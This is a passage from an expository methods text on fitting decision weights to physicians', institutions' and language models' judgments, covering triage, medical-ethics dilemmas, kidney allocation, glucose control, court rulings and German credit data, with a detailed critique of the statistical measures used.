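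The rheumatologists' results give some support for the equation. Kirwan and Currey fitted a policy to each specialist's judgments on each of two occasions, a year apart. The predicted judgments correlated at 0.83 between the two occasions, compared with 0.70 for the actual judgments. The specialists' policies were therefore more stable than their answers, and some of the remaining change was probably error in estimating the weights.

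However, an equation isn't the only way to reduce noise. Averaging n earlier answers to the same pair raises their correlation with the next answer to

ρ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table applies this to two physicians whose equations both have a linear fit of 0.80 on pairs that weren't used to fit them.

| Predictor of the physician's next answer | Retest reliability 0.73 | Retest reliability 0.99 |
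|---|---|---|
| One earlier answer | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Average of three earlier answers | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| The physician's equation | 0.80 | 0.80 |

For the less reliable physician, the equation does better than a single answer but only as well as the average of three. For the more reliable physician, it does much worse than a single answer because it leaves out a stable rule that the physician follows.

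This is the main objection to using the equation as the standard. If the equation left out a physician's exception for newborns with heart valve disease, for example, it would penalize a language model for making the same exception. But consistency alone doesn't justify an exception, since a physician could also consistently favor patients who resemble the physician.

After the repeated sessions, the researcher can show the physician the pairs on which their usual answer contradicts their equation, mixed with some on which the two agree so that the purpose is less obvious. For each pair, the physician makes a final choice and gives a reason. If the physician stands by an answer that contradicts the equation, and the reason applies to other patients, the researcher adds it to the equation as a new term. If the physician changes their mind, the original equation was closer to their considered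 view than their earlier answer was.

The revised equation is the better standard for comparing weights because it removes most of the noise. For unusual cases, where the equation is least trustworthy, it is better to use the physician's repeated answers.

### Mistakes about outcomes and differences in values

A researcher can say that a judge's weights are wrong when an outcome supplies the standard. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) applied such a standard to the 97 nurses who had judged patients on paper and on a mannequin. They compared the typical nurse's weights with those that best indicated whether a patient went on to intensive care, resuscitation or death.

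| Attribute | Nurses' weight (written cases) | Weight indicated by the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Heart rate | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Level of consciousness | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Temperature stands out because nurses seem to give it three times as much weight as they should. But Yang and Thompson calculated these weights from the simple correlation between each attribute and the nurses' judgments, without holding the other attributes fixed. If feverish patients also had fast pulses, a nurse who looked only at heart rate would appear to use temperature too. Their regression suggests that something like this happened. Once it included heart rate, breathing rate and consciousness, adding temperature did not improve its predictions of the nurses' judgments on the written cases.

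The outcome also depends partly on clinicians' judgment, because staff see the same vital signs when they decide who goes to intensive care. A large weight on breathing rate in the "true" policy may partly reflect how staff respond to breathing rate.

A nurse who accepts that temperature is a poor indicator of risk has a reason to give it less weight, but a physician who learns that a model puts more weight on pain than they do has no comparable reason to change. Averaging ten physicians' estimates of a patient's risk of admission usually gives a figure closer to the truth, because their errors tend to cancel. When they differ over how much pain matters, the average is a compromise, and no later event will show that it was more accurate than their individual views.

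Different weights can also be correct in different places. The Brunswik Society cites a 1991 study by Tape, Heckerling, Ornato and Wigton of physicians' judgments about pneumonia in three American states. The study showed the importance of examining how predictable the illness is and how well each sign indicates it. If fever is a better sign of pneumonia in one state than in another, physicians there should rely on it more. In a triage study that doesn't state the medical risk, such local knowledge would look like a difference in values. Waiting time could raise the same problem because a week's wait may mean something different to a physician whose clinic is always full.

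Accuracy studies are also little help in deciding whose values should set the standard. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, experts had a lower average G than novices (0.68 against 0.83), but the two groups had faced different tasks. After adjustment for how predictable the tasks were, experts were more consistent than novices but no better at matching the outcome's weights. Experience may therefore make a physician a more consistent standard, but that doesn't mean the physician's view of how much pain should count has more authority than a patient's. Kohane's plan to collect decisions from both lay people and professionals would let researchers compare a model with each group.

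## Weights recovered from language models in medicine

Kohane's triage experiment compared three models with one physician but did not identify which attributes drove their choices. In the ValuePrism study, Chandak, Kohane and colleagues compared twelve models with 25 physicians on 50 dilemmas and fitted a policy to each judge. They published every judge's fitted profile, so we can check how much the results depend on how they calculated the profiles.

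### Fifty dilemmas and four values

The attributes are four principles that are widely used in medical ethics:

- **Autonomy:** respecting the patient's right to make informed decisions
- **Beneficence:** acting in the patient's best interest
- **Nonmaleficence:** avoiding foreseeable harm
- **Justice:** sharing benefits, risks and resources fairly

Each case offers two incompatible recommendations. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. One recommendation is to continue all treatment, as her parents want, and the other is to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Each recommendation has a value tag (+1, −1 or 0) for each principle.

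GPT-5.2, one of the tested models, drafted the cases and tags. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended on clinical evidence or because it was clear who had the authority to decide. They edited the text of 24 of the remaining 50 cases and changed the tags in 18.

Every case had to meet four constraints:

- A value can't have the same nonzero tag on both options, because it would cancel out of the difference vector.
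- At least two values must be at stake.
- The options must conflict, by promoting different values, violating different values, or taking opposite sides on one value.
- An option that only violates values can't be paired with one that promotes any.

Together, these guarantee that every difference vector has at least one positive and one negative entry, like the trade-off pairs in the triage set. In the earlier psychiatric case, holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. If discharge promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and leaves the other two values unaffected, the difference vector (hold minus discharge) is (−2, 1, 2, −1), in the order listed above.

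Autonomy conflicts with nonmaleficence in 28 cases, but justice conflicts with it in only 12, so there is less evidence about how judges trade off justice and nonmaleficence.

### Consistent models and divided physicians

Chandak and colleagues told each model to advise the patient as an experienced physician would, and asked it about every case ten times at a temperature of 1. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o-mini recorded which option they recommended. The physicians, a convenience sample recruited mainly through American academic medical centers, answered each case once.

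The measure of disagreement was entropy. If a share p of the answers to a case favor the first option,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they split evenly. Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of 0, meaning they gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to an 18-to-7 split. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa for the physicians, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.244.

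The physicians' entropy reflects disagreement between people, so these figures don't show that models are more consistent than physicians. Each physician might also have given the same answer ten times. The comparison still matters to patients, who can get a second opinion from another physician but will probably get the same advice if they ask the same model again.

The repeats also couldn't reveal an order effect, because the models saw the two options in the same order all ten times. Each physician saw them in a random order.

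The paraphrase test gives better evidence that the models responded to the content of the cases. Reversing the value-laden phrases, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A now preferred treatment B, for example, changed 23% of choices in the three models tested. Rewording changed under 9%. In the 77% of choices that stayed the same after a reversal, the model might have given autonomy little weight, or it might have been following some other detail of the case. Fitting weights to the original and reversed cases together could help separate these explanations, because nearly everything else about the patient stays fixed.

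### From choices to value shares

Chandak and colleagues fitted the logistic regression described earlier, with the four tag differences as attributes and no order term. They then converted the four coefficients into shares that add up to 100%, using a function called the softmax:

share of value v = exp(w_v / T) / Σ exp(w_u / T)

The sum runs over all four values. The constant T, which they set to 0.262, controls how strongly differences between coefficients show up in the shares. (It is unrelated to the temperature used for the models' answers.)

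To compare two profiles, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

P and Q are the two sets of shares and M is their average. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that don't overlap at all. Chandak and colleagues used a pooled profile fitted to all the physicians' votes as the standard. They also resampled the panel, compared each physician with a pooled profile of the others, and found that 95% of the physicians' distances were below 0.147.

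| Judge | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Distance from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| Mistral Large | 22.1% | 32.7% | 21.1% | 24.1% | 0.043 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.9% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 25.6% | 0.094 |
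| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17.3% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 39.7% | 0.095 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19.1% | 66.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.109 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

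Eight models fell within the physicians' range. In the other four, autonomy had between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the pooled physicians. Whether a model fell within the range also depended on its other weights. Autonomy had a smaller share in GLM than in Sonar Pro, which fell outside the range, but GLM fell within it because its other shares were closer to the physicians'. A hospital that cares mainly about autonomy should therefore check that share directly instead of relying on the overall distance from the physicians' weights.

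### Decisiveness leaks into the shares

The softmax depends on the length of the coefficient vector as well as its direction, so two judges who make the same trade-offs can get different shares. Here is the same policy at three levels of decisiveness:

| Coefficients | Resulting shares |
|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 | 33%, 27%, 22%, 18% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 41%, 28%, 19%, 13% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 56%, 26%, 12%, 6% |

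The last value's share falls from 18% to 6%, although its weight relative to the others never changes.

Chandak and colleagues chose T by simulating 500 judges with known weights and finding the value that best recovered them. This doesn't solve the problem, because every simulated judge had the same amount of noise and weights that added up to 1. The calibration works for judges as decisive as the simulated ones, such as the one in the middle row. It overstates the differences between the weights of more decisive judges and understates them for less decisive ones.

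We can calculate the effect of coefficient size from the published shares, because multiplying all of a judge's coefficients by a number s is the same as raising each share to the power s and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If GPT-5.2's coefficients were half as large, its autonomy share would be 14% and its distance from the physicians would fall from 0.176 to 0.083, well inside their range. Conversely, a physician with exactly the pooled trade-offs but coefficients four times as large would have a distance of 0.16 and count as an outlier.

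"Decisiveness" also differs from repeatability in these models. If one option promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and the other does the reverse, GPT-5.2's shares imply log-odds of 2 × 0.262 × ln(67.6 / 6.1) = 1.26 for the first option, or a probability of 78%. Yet GPT-5.2 gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 80% of the cases. Most of the "noise" in its equation is therefore probably a stable response to details that the tags leave out, such as the patient's prognosis, rather than randomness. A model that responds strongly to such details will have even shares and look balanced, even if it never weighs the four values against one another. That could be true of Mistral, whose shares are the most even in the table.

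The order of the shares is safer to interpret, because changing the length of the coefficient vector can't alter it. Autonomy came first for 12 of the 25 physicians and for none of the models. It came last for six models (the four outliers, GLM and Llama) and for none of the physicians. Decisiveness can't explain this contrast, but the contrast is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be. The models chose alike in 60% to 92% of cases, and a shared response to a few cases could have lowered autonomy's share for several of them at once.

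### Pooled physicians and repeated answers

Pooling the physicians' votes makes the weights in their profile more equal. If one physician picks the option that favors autonomy 95% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time, the average is 72.5%, which is a log-odds of 0.97. The average of their separate log-odds is 1.47. The more the physicians differ, the smaller the pooled coefficients become and the closer the softmax shares get to 25%.

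Chandak and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model, which raised the physicians' share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8% and lowered the share for justice from 12.9% to 5.0%. Multiplying the pooled coefficients by 1.6 would give 55% for autonomy and 8% for justice, so much of the change looks like a difference in the coefficients' overall size. The hierarchical model also adds a term for each case, so flattening may not be the only cause.

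Estimation error has the opposite effect on individual physicians, because it widens their range and makes the models look more typical than they should. With one answer to each of 50 cases, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 0.2 to 0.3. Because T is 0.262, an error of that size multiplies or divides a value's share, relative to the others, by two or three. The physicians' autonomy shares ranged from 17% to 81%, but some of that spread must be error. In the hierarchical model, which corrects for some of this error, the same four models each had a probability above 97% of being outliers, and Claude, GLM, Llama and Ernie had probabilities between 88% and 94%.

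The models' repeated answers cause a different problem in the test of whether a judge favors some values over others. The test compares the full policy with one in which all four weights are equal. As in Allison's test, the statistic, Λ, is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits. With three degrees of freedom, a Λ above 7.81 is significant at the 5% level. But Chandak and colleagues entered the ten answers to each case as independent observations. If a model always gives the same answer to a case, this multiplies Λ by ten without adding information, so a Λ above about 0.78 on single answers is enough for significance. A perfectly repeatable judge with equal weights would exceed 0.78 about 85% of the time because of how it happened to respond to details outside the tags.

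Ten of the twelve models had significantly unequal weights, which is about what we would expect even if all of them weighted the values equally. The test is also inconsistent between models and physicians. Gemini's weights were significantly unequal with shares from 11% to 36%, but one physician's were not, with shares from 6% to 52%. The results for individual physicians are more trustworthy because each gave one answer per case. Eleven of the 25 had significantly unequal weights, while chance would produce about one. Testing the models on their majority answers, with each case counted once, would make the two groups comparable.

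Repeating the same 50 cases also doesn't test whether a model's profile would be the same on 50 new ones. The published intervals for the models' distances reflect only uncertainty about the physicians. A later test of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a profile can shift easily. Its majority recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in only six cases, but its autonomy share was twice as large (12.0%) and its distance from the physicians was 0.141, just inside their range.

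### When physicians change the tags

Eight physicians re-tagged the cases without seeing the original tags. Chandak and colleagues replaced a tag only when a majority agreed on a different one, which changed 38 of the 400 tags. They kept the original for the 142 tags on which there was no majority.

After this small revision, only 2 of the 12 models still ranked all four values in the same order, and only 6 kept the same top value. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable, with 59 of the 66 pairs of models staying in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.788). Gemini and Mistral remained closest to the physicians, while GPT-5.2, Grok and Sonar Pro remained furthest away. A faulty tag affects both the model's policy and the physicians' policy, so some of the error cancels out when we compare them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 weighs these dilemmas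 differently from the physicians than that the model puts beneficence first.

### Kidney allocation

Scenarios that state their attributes literally avoid disputes over how to tag them. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, the first set of 14 scenarios described patients by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine scenarios varied one attribute at a time. Models generally favored the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less reliable on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer.

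The second set measured relative weights using eight patients, covering every combination of age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (either no other major problems or skin cancer in remission). Dickerson and colleagues compared 289 people's choices on all 28 pairs with the choices from 30 runs of each model. People gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always picked the lighter drinker, and the two DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient.

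All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients, but this is weak evidence about the models' weights, because only nine of the 28 pairs involve a trade-off.

Dickerson and colleagues compare the single-attribute pattern to a lexicographic rule, like the risk-first rule in the triage example. The data fit such a rule but don't establish it. For a judge who ranks age above drinking and above health, only one pair tests whether age outweighs both together. That pair compares a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission to a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. A judge who makes trade-offs could reasonably decide that a 40-year age difference matters more than drinking and health combined. Closer ages, such as 30 and 35, would make a better test.

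A third set included scenarios that had divided people in earlier research. In that set, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to waiting time and obesity. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it far more often than the models did.

They then trained four open-weight models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each person. Training raised the models' accuracy from 54–58% to 69–77%. A simple decision tree trained on the same decisions reached 78%, so the best language model was close to what such methods could achieve. Training also brought the models' preferences about drinking closer to people's, which suggests that it changed their attribute weights, not just their consistency. But when the trained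 models could choose a coin flip, more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

### Glucose control

Chandak and colleagues gave five commercial models pairs of glucose-monitoring summaries for simulated people with type 1 diabetes and asked which summary showed better control. They used the answers to rank the summaries, then compared the rankings with the Glycemia Risk Index, an equation that served as the expert standard.

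That index is itself a captured policy. According to *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, 330 clinicians ranked glucose records from 225 adults, and researchers used regression to build a formula that predicted the rankings. Pylov, Sterner Isaksson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of continuous glucose monitoring on glycaemic risk index in adults*, use it to evaluate glucose monitoring. The formula is

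index = 3.0 × very low + 2.4 × low + 1.6 × very high + 0.8 × high

where each term is the percentage of time that glucose spends in that range, and a higher total is worse. An hour of mildly low glucose therefore counts three times as much as an hour of mildly high glucose.

Newer models correlated more strongly with the index than older ones did, which Chandak and colleagues interpret as a shift toward expert consensus. But when they made small changes to the summaries, some models differed from the index in how they weighed mildly low glucose against mildly high glucose.

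High correlations can hide such a difference. Time in range, a simpler measure than the index, treats every hour outside the target range alike. In *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage*, a study of 147 children in Saudi Arabia who rarely had low glucose, the two measures correlated at −0.94. (The correlation is negative because more time in range means less risk.) A model that weighted high and low glucose equally could therefore agree closely with the index in such a group.

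As with the nurses' use of temperature, simple correlations would be misleading estimates of the weights here. The formula penalizes low glucose heavily, but children who spent more time with low glucose tended to have slightly better scores on the index (a correlation of −0.24), probably because they spent less time with high glucose.

Time in range and the index can rank the same two patients differently. Suppose one patient has mildly low glucose 4% of the time and mildly high glucose 20% of the time, while another has 1% and 26%. The first has more time in range (76% against 73%), but the second has the better index score (23.2 against 25.6, where lower is better).

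### Responding to a patient's stated preferences

The studies so far estimate a model's default weights. Doctors are supposed to adjust their advice to each patient's preferences, and Basu (2026) tested whether models do so in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*. Basu gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 two cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, such as putting quality of life ahead of length of life, for a total of 104 trials at a temperature of zero.

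Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5. Basu measured sensitivity as the absolute difference between the ratings with and without a preference, divided by 4, the largest difference the scale allows.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average sensitivity | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 75% |
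| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values in every trial that stated them, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum change, apparently because of dividing by four twice. The correct range is 13% to 27%, which matches the sensitivities in the table.

Even the corrected figures understate how much of the possible change the models made. A model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, so its sensitivity to a request for gentler treatment can't exceed 0.25. Some preferences also don't clearly call for more or less aggressive treatment. A patient who wants to make their own decisions may want more options instead, and Basu found the smallest changes for autonomy (0.09).

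ValuePrism shows a similar gap between what models write and what they recommend. The models' explanations mentioned an average of 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally, but their choices rarely varied. A model's mention of a patient's wishes is therefore weak evidence that those wishes affected its advice.

Basu's design isolates the effect of a preference because nothing else in the case changes. But with two cases and one run each, chance variation could account for the differences between models. He also tried six prompts meant to make GPT-5.2 more responsive. The best two raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four of eight preferences to five, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. No physicians judged the same cases, so there is no expert standard for how much the advice should have changed.

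## Court and credit decisions: consistent models with different weights

A physician can judge perhaps a hundred cases for a study, but an institution may have records of thousands of decisions. In the 2026 workshop paper *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett use such records as the expert standard. They fit the same regression to the institution's past decisions and to a language model's decisions, then take the cosine between the two sets of coefficients. Each decision concerns a single case rather than a pair, so the regression uses attribute values instead of difference vectors.

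The first institution is the European Court of Human Rights. Ten models judged 1,000 cases under Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial, and the regression used yes-or-no attributes of each case. The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the court's was between 0.82 and 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4, and between 0.59 and 0.75 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7. It was within 0.09 of zero for Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would match the court.

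Models with higher cosines also reached the court's verdict more often (r = 0.85). This is largely expected, because the lens model equation implies that, among models with similar linear fits, those with weights closer to the standard's will nearly always agree with it more. The correlation still suggests that the models' accuracy differed mainly because their weights differed, not because some were more erratic.

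It also pools three prompting conditions, a plain prompt and two attempts to correct the weights. The 30 points aren't independent, because each of the ten models appears three times. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.71 to 0.93 if we count 30 points, but from 0.47 to 0.96 if we count only ten. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

### Predictable answers that don't match the standard

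The second dataset contains 1,000 German loans with 20 attributes each, such as the loan's length and the applicant's savings. Weller and Barkett ran five of the ten models on it and scored them on 600 loans, half labeled "good risk" and half "bad risk", so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Model | Cosine with the standard | Accuracy | AUC of the model's own policy | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
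| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 | 53.5% | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.03 | 52.5% | 0.93 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.03 | 48.3% | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.04 | 48.8% | 0.94 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.25 | 44.2% | 0.94 | 50.5% |

The area under the curve (AUC) here measures how well a policy fitted to a model's answers predicts that model's answers on other loans. It is the probability that the policy gives a higher score to a randomly chosen applicant the model rated good than to a randomly chosen applicant the model rated bad. The AUC is 0.5 if the attributes don't help predict the model's answers and 1 if they separate the two groups perfectly.

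AUCs above 0.9 would be hard to get from a model that applied its weights inconsistently. Suppose that Claude, the most accurate of the five, had exactly the standard's weights but applied them erratically. The standard's equation is right on 71.5% of the loans, and Claude was right on 53.5%. To do that much worse, Claude would have to depart from the equation at random on about 42% of applicants. A regression on its answers would then have an AUC of about 0.58, but the actual AUC was 0.91.

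GPT-5.4-nano provides separate evidence, since it was right on only about 265 of 600 loans. Random errors can lower expected accuracy to 50% but no further, and coin flips would do that badly only about once in 400 tries. The model must have been responding to some attributes in the opposite direction from the standard.

Asking the models the same questions repeatedly, as in the triage study, would test this directly. The erratic version of Claude would give the same answer twice only 51% of the time, while a consistent model with its own weights would nearly always repeat its answer. The comparison should use kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because DeepSeek, for example, would match its earlier answers 90% of the time even if it picked its 5.5% at random.

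The second check is to split the applicants in half, fit a policy to the model's answers in each half, and take the cosine between the two policies. If this cosine is high, the model has a stable policy that differs from the standard's. If it is also near zero, the weights are too poorly estimated to compare with anything. This could happen with DeepSeek, which rated only about 33 of the 600 applicants good, fewer than two per attribute. The standard's weights need the same check.

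### The accuracy correlation in the credit data

Weller and Barkett conclude that the link between weights and accuracy is unreliable for credit. The pooled correlation is 0.77, but it drops to 0.36 without GPT-5.4-nano. (Their workshop abstract gives 0.15, a figure that they later replaced after correcting the coefficients.)

The pooling seems to explain much of this. With the plain prompt alone, the five cosines and accuracies in the table correlate at 0.95, and leaving out GPT-5.4-nano doesn't weaken the correlation. With only five models, the interval runs from 0.43 to almost 1, but nothing in the published results suggests that closer weights stop helping in the credit data. The corrective prompts probably obscured the relationship by changing how many applicants the models rated good. When half the applicants in a sample are good and half are bad, a model that rates nearly all of them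 good is right about half the time, whatever its weights are.

### How predictable the institutions are

The standards were much less predictable than the models. A regression on the same attributes has an AUC of 0.71 for the court's rulings and 0.78 for the loans, which limits how well a model can do by copying the fitted weights. On the balanced set of loans, where chance agreement is 50%, the regression's 71.5% accuracy corresponds to a kappa of 0.43. A model with weights proportional to the regression's (a cosine of 1) and no noise would also score only 0.43.

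A model can exceed this limit if it uses something the equation leaves out, such as an interaction between two attributes or a detail in the text of a judgment. The full text may not help much, though. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) reports that text-based predictions of the court's rulings averaged 68.83% accuracy on a realistic test set.

We also can't tell how much of the court's unpredictability comes from inconsistency and how much from legally relevant facts missing from the attributes, because a court rarely hears the same case twice.

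### What the credit labels record

The credit labels record how the loans turned out, although Weller and Barkett treat them as a bank's decisions and the fitted weights as its policy. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, "good" means that the borrower complied with the contract. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that everyone in the sample had received a loan, between 1973 and 1975, and that bad loans were oversampled. The weights are therefore fitted to an outcome, like the IQ scores in Hammond's inkblot study. They describe how repayment varied among people the bank had already accepted, and the AUC of 0.78 reflects how hard repayment is to predict, not how inconsistent the loan officers were.

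Weller and Barkett cite the older release, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which also has serious coding errors. The University of Hamburg's *Datei Kredit.sav, Variablenbeschreibung und Umkodierungen* reproduces a German code table, with the share of good and bad loans in each category. We can use this table to see how the errors would affect a sensible judge.

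| Label in the 1994 release | Meaning in the German table | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| No checking account | Balance of 200 marks or more, or a salary account | 88% |
| Critical account, or credits at other banks | Earlier loans at this bank settled without problems | 83% |
| No credits taken, or all paid back duly | Slow repayment in the past | 38% |

If the models saw the 1994 labels, they would have read that borrowers with a spotless record had critical accounts, and that slow payers had always paid on time. A model that sensibly preferred borrowers described as paying on time would then look badly misaligned. Its answers would still be highly predictable from the attributes, so the mislabeling would produce the high AUC, near-zero cosine, and accuracy near or below chance seen in the results. The fitted weights would differ from the standard's without any difference in priorities.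 Rerunning the models with the corrected labels would show whether this explanation is right.

Miscoding may not be the whole explanation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, 2025) used a different set of loans and also found that language models ranked the attributes quite differently from a conventional model trained on the defaults. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that language models may be poorly suited to the task.

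They also favor the explanation that models can learn settled public doctrine from their training text but not the contested social judgments of a bank, which would account for the contrast with the court. This is doubtful because the credit labels record whether borrowers repaid, not anyone's social judgment. Court rulings are also public, so some models may have seen the verdicts in training. Testing models on cases decided after their training ended would show whether that matters.

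### Telling a model which weights to use

To correct models that were consistent but had the wrong weights, Weller and Barkett tried stating the right ones by putting the institution's past policy into the prompt. For the court, the cosine rose for eight of the ten models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Cosine with the court, plain prompt | After stating the court's policy |
|---|---|---|
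| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The first three gains were statistically significant. Mistral and DeepSeek also began near zero but did not improve significantly, so the remedy doesn't always work when the starting match is poor.

In another condition, each model received feedback on how its decisions had deviated from the institution's. Claude's cosine rose to 0.70, about as much as with the stated policy, but Grok's cosine with the court fell from 0.84 without help to 0.50 with the feedback.

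For the loans, stating the policy raised all five cosines, but none got above 0.21. Before individual feedback, Grok rated 37.5% of applicants good. After the feedback, which told it that this was below the historical rate of 70%, it rated 99.5% of them good. At that rate, 600 applicants produce three bad ratings, far too few to estimate 20 weights, and Weller and Barkett left the result out of their comparison.

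Grok's overcorrection shows the difference between weights and thresholds. A model can approve more applicants by lowering the score it requires, without changing how it trades one attribute against another. The cosine ignores the threshold, just as a correlation missed the Scottish GPs' greater readiness to prescribe. Feedback about an approval rate therefore gives a model information about its threshold but not its weights. The 70% target also resulted from how the sample was drawn. The bank had lent to all 1,000 people, so 99.5% is closer to what it did.

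Accuracy can even improve while the weights move further from the target. In *JudgeProfile*, listing the six most important attributes in the prompt raised the accuracy of one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, from 63.8% to 66.8%, but lowered the cosine between its weights and the target weights from 0.59 to 0.54. With twelve attributes, combining the model's judgments of each attribute outside the model, using the target weights, raised accuracy to 69.2% and the cosine to 0.67. A researcher who trusts a model to assess pain or risk, but not to weigh them, could do the same in triage, though this would lose any exceptions that the equation leaves out.

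### When the standard is objectionable

Weller and Barkett calculated how much of each coefficient vector came from two of the loan attributes, foreign-worker status and a variable that combines sex with marital status. In the standard's vector, their shares were 0.13 and 0.16, similar to those of job tenure (0.17) and housing (0.16). The models' average shares were 0.11 and 0.08. After Weller and Barkett stated the policy, the models relied more on checking accounts (0.18 to 0.35) and loan length (0.06 to 0.18). The share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models and rose in none, while the share for sex and marital status barely changed.

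Weller and Barkett suggest that the models may be declining to discriminate, but they also consider that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a larger share for one attribute leaves less for the others. A refusal to use these two attributes also cannot explain the low cosines. A model that ignored them but copied every other weight exactly would still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.13 − 0.16) = 0.84 if the shares are parts of the vector's squared length, or 0.98 if they are parts of the length itself.

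The shares also don't show whom an attribute favors. In the German table, 33 of the 37 foreign workers repaid (89%), compared with 69% of everyone else. The bank may have lent only to the safest foreign applicants, in which case its strictness toward foreign workers would make them look like better borrowers in the repayment data. The table's numerical codes, which according to the table came from experienced loan officers, seem to run from worse to better on most attributes, and they put foreign workers below other borrowers. Nobody can recover borrowers' sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who were married, separated or divorced.

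So the dataset can't show that this bank discriminated. But suppose another bank's records did show its officers marking down women and foreign workers. A model that ignored both attributes would have a cosine of 0.84 or 0.98 with those officers, and one that copied the discrimination would have 1.00. The second model would be better aligned by the match score alone, so someone has to judge separately whether a model should copy the bank's policy. Judging models by repayment outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because an attribute may predict repayment even if a lender has no right to use it.

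A bank might want to remove the objectionable part of its policy and keep the rest. If sex is left out of the regression, correlated attributes such as job tenure would absorb some of its effect, so it is better to estimate all the weights together, set the weight on sex to zero, and compare the model with the edited policy. The report should also list the weights on protected attributes separately, with their signs, because a model can have a cosine of 0.98 whether it ignores those attributes or uses them.

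## Whether the model knows about a weight it does not use

A low G shows that a model's weights differ from the expert's, but not why. Suppose a model gives pain and waiting time the same weights as the expert in the triage example but gives medical risk no weight. Over all 351 pairs, its G with the expert is 0.60. The model may have failed to detect the risk, perhaps because the record describes it in unfamiliar terms. It may have read the risk correctly without knowing how much this expert cares about it. Or it may know the expert's weight and not apply it. The choices could be identical in all three cases, so we can't determine which explanation is right by analyzing them further.

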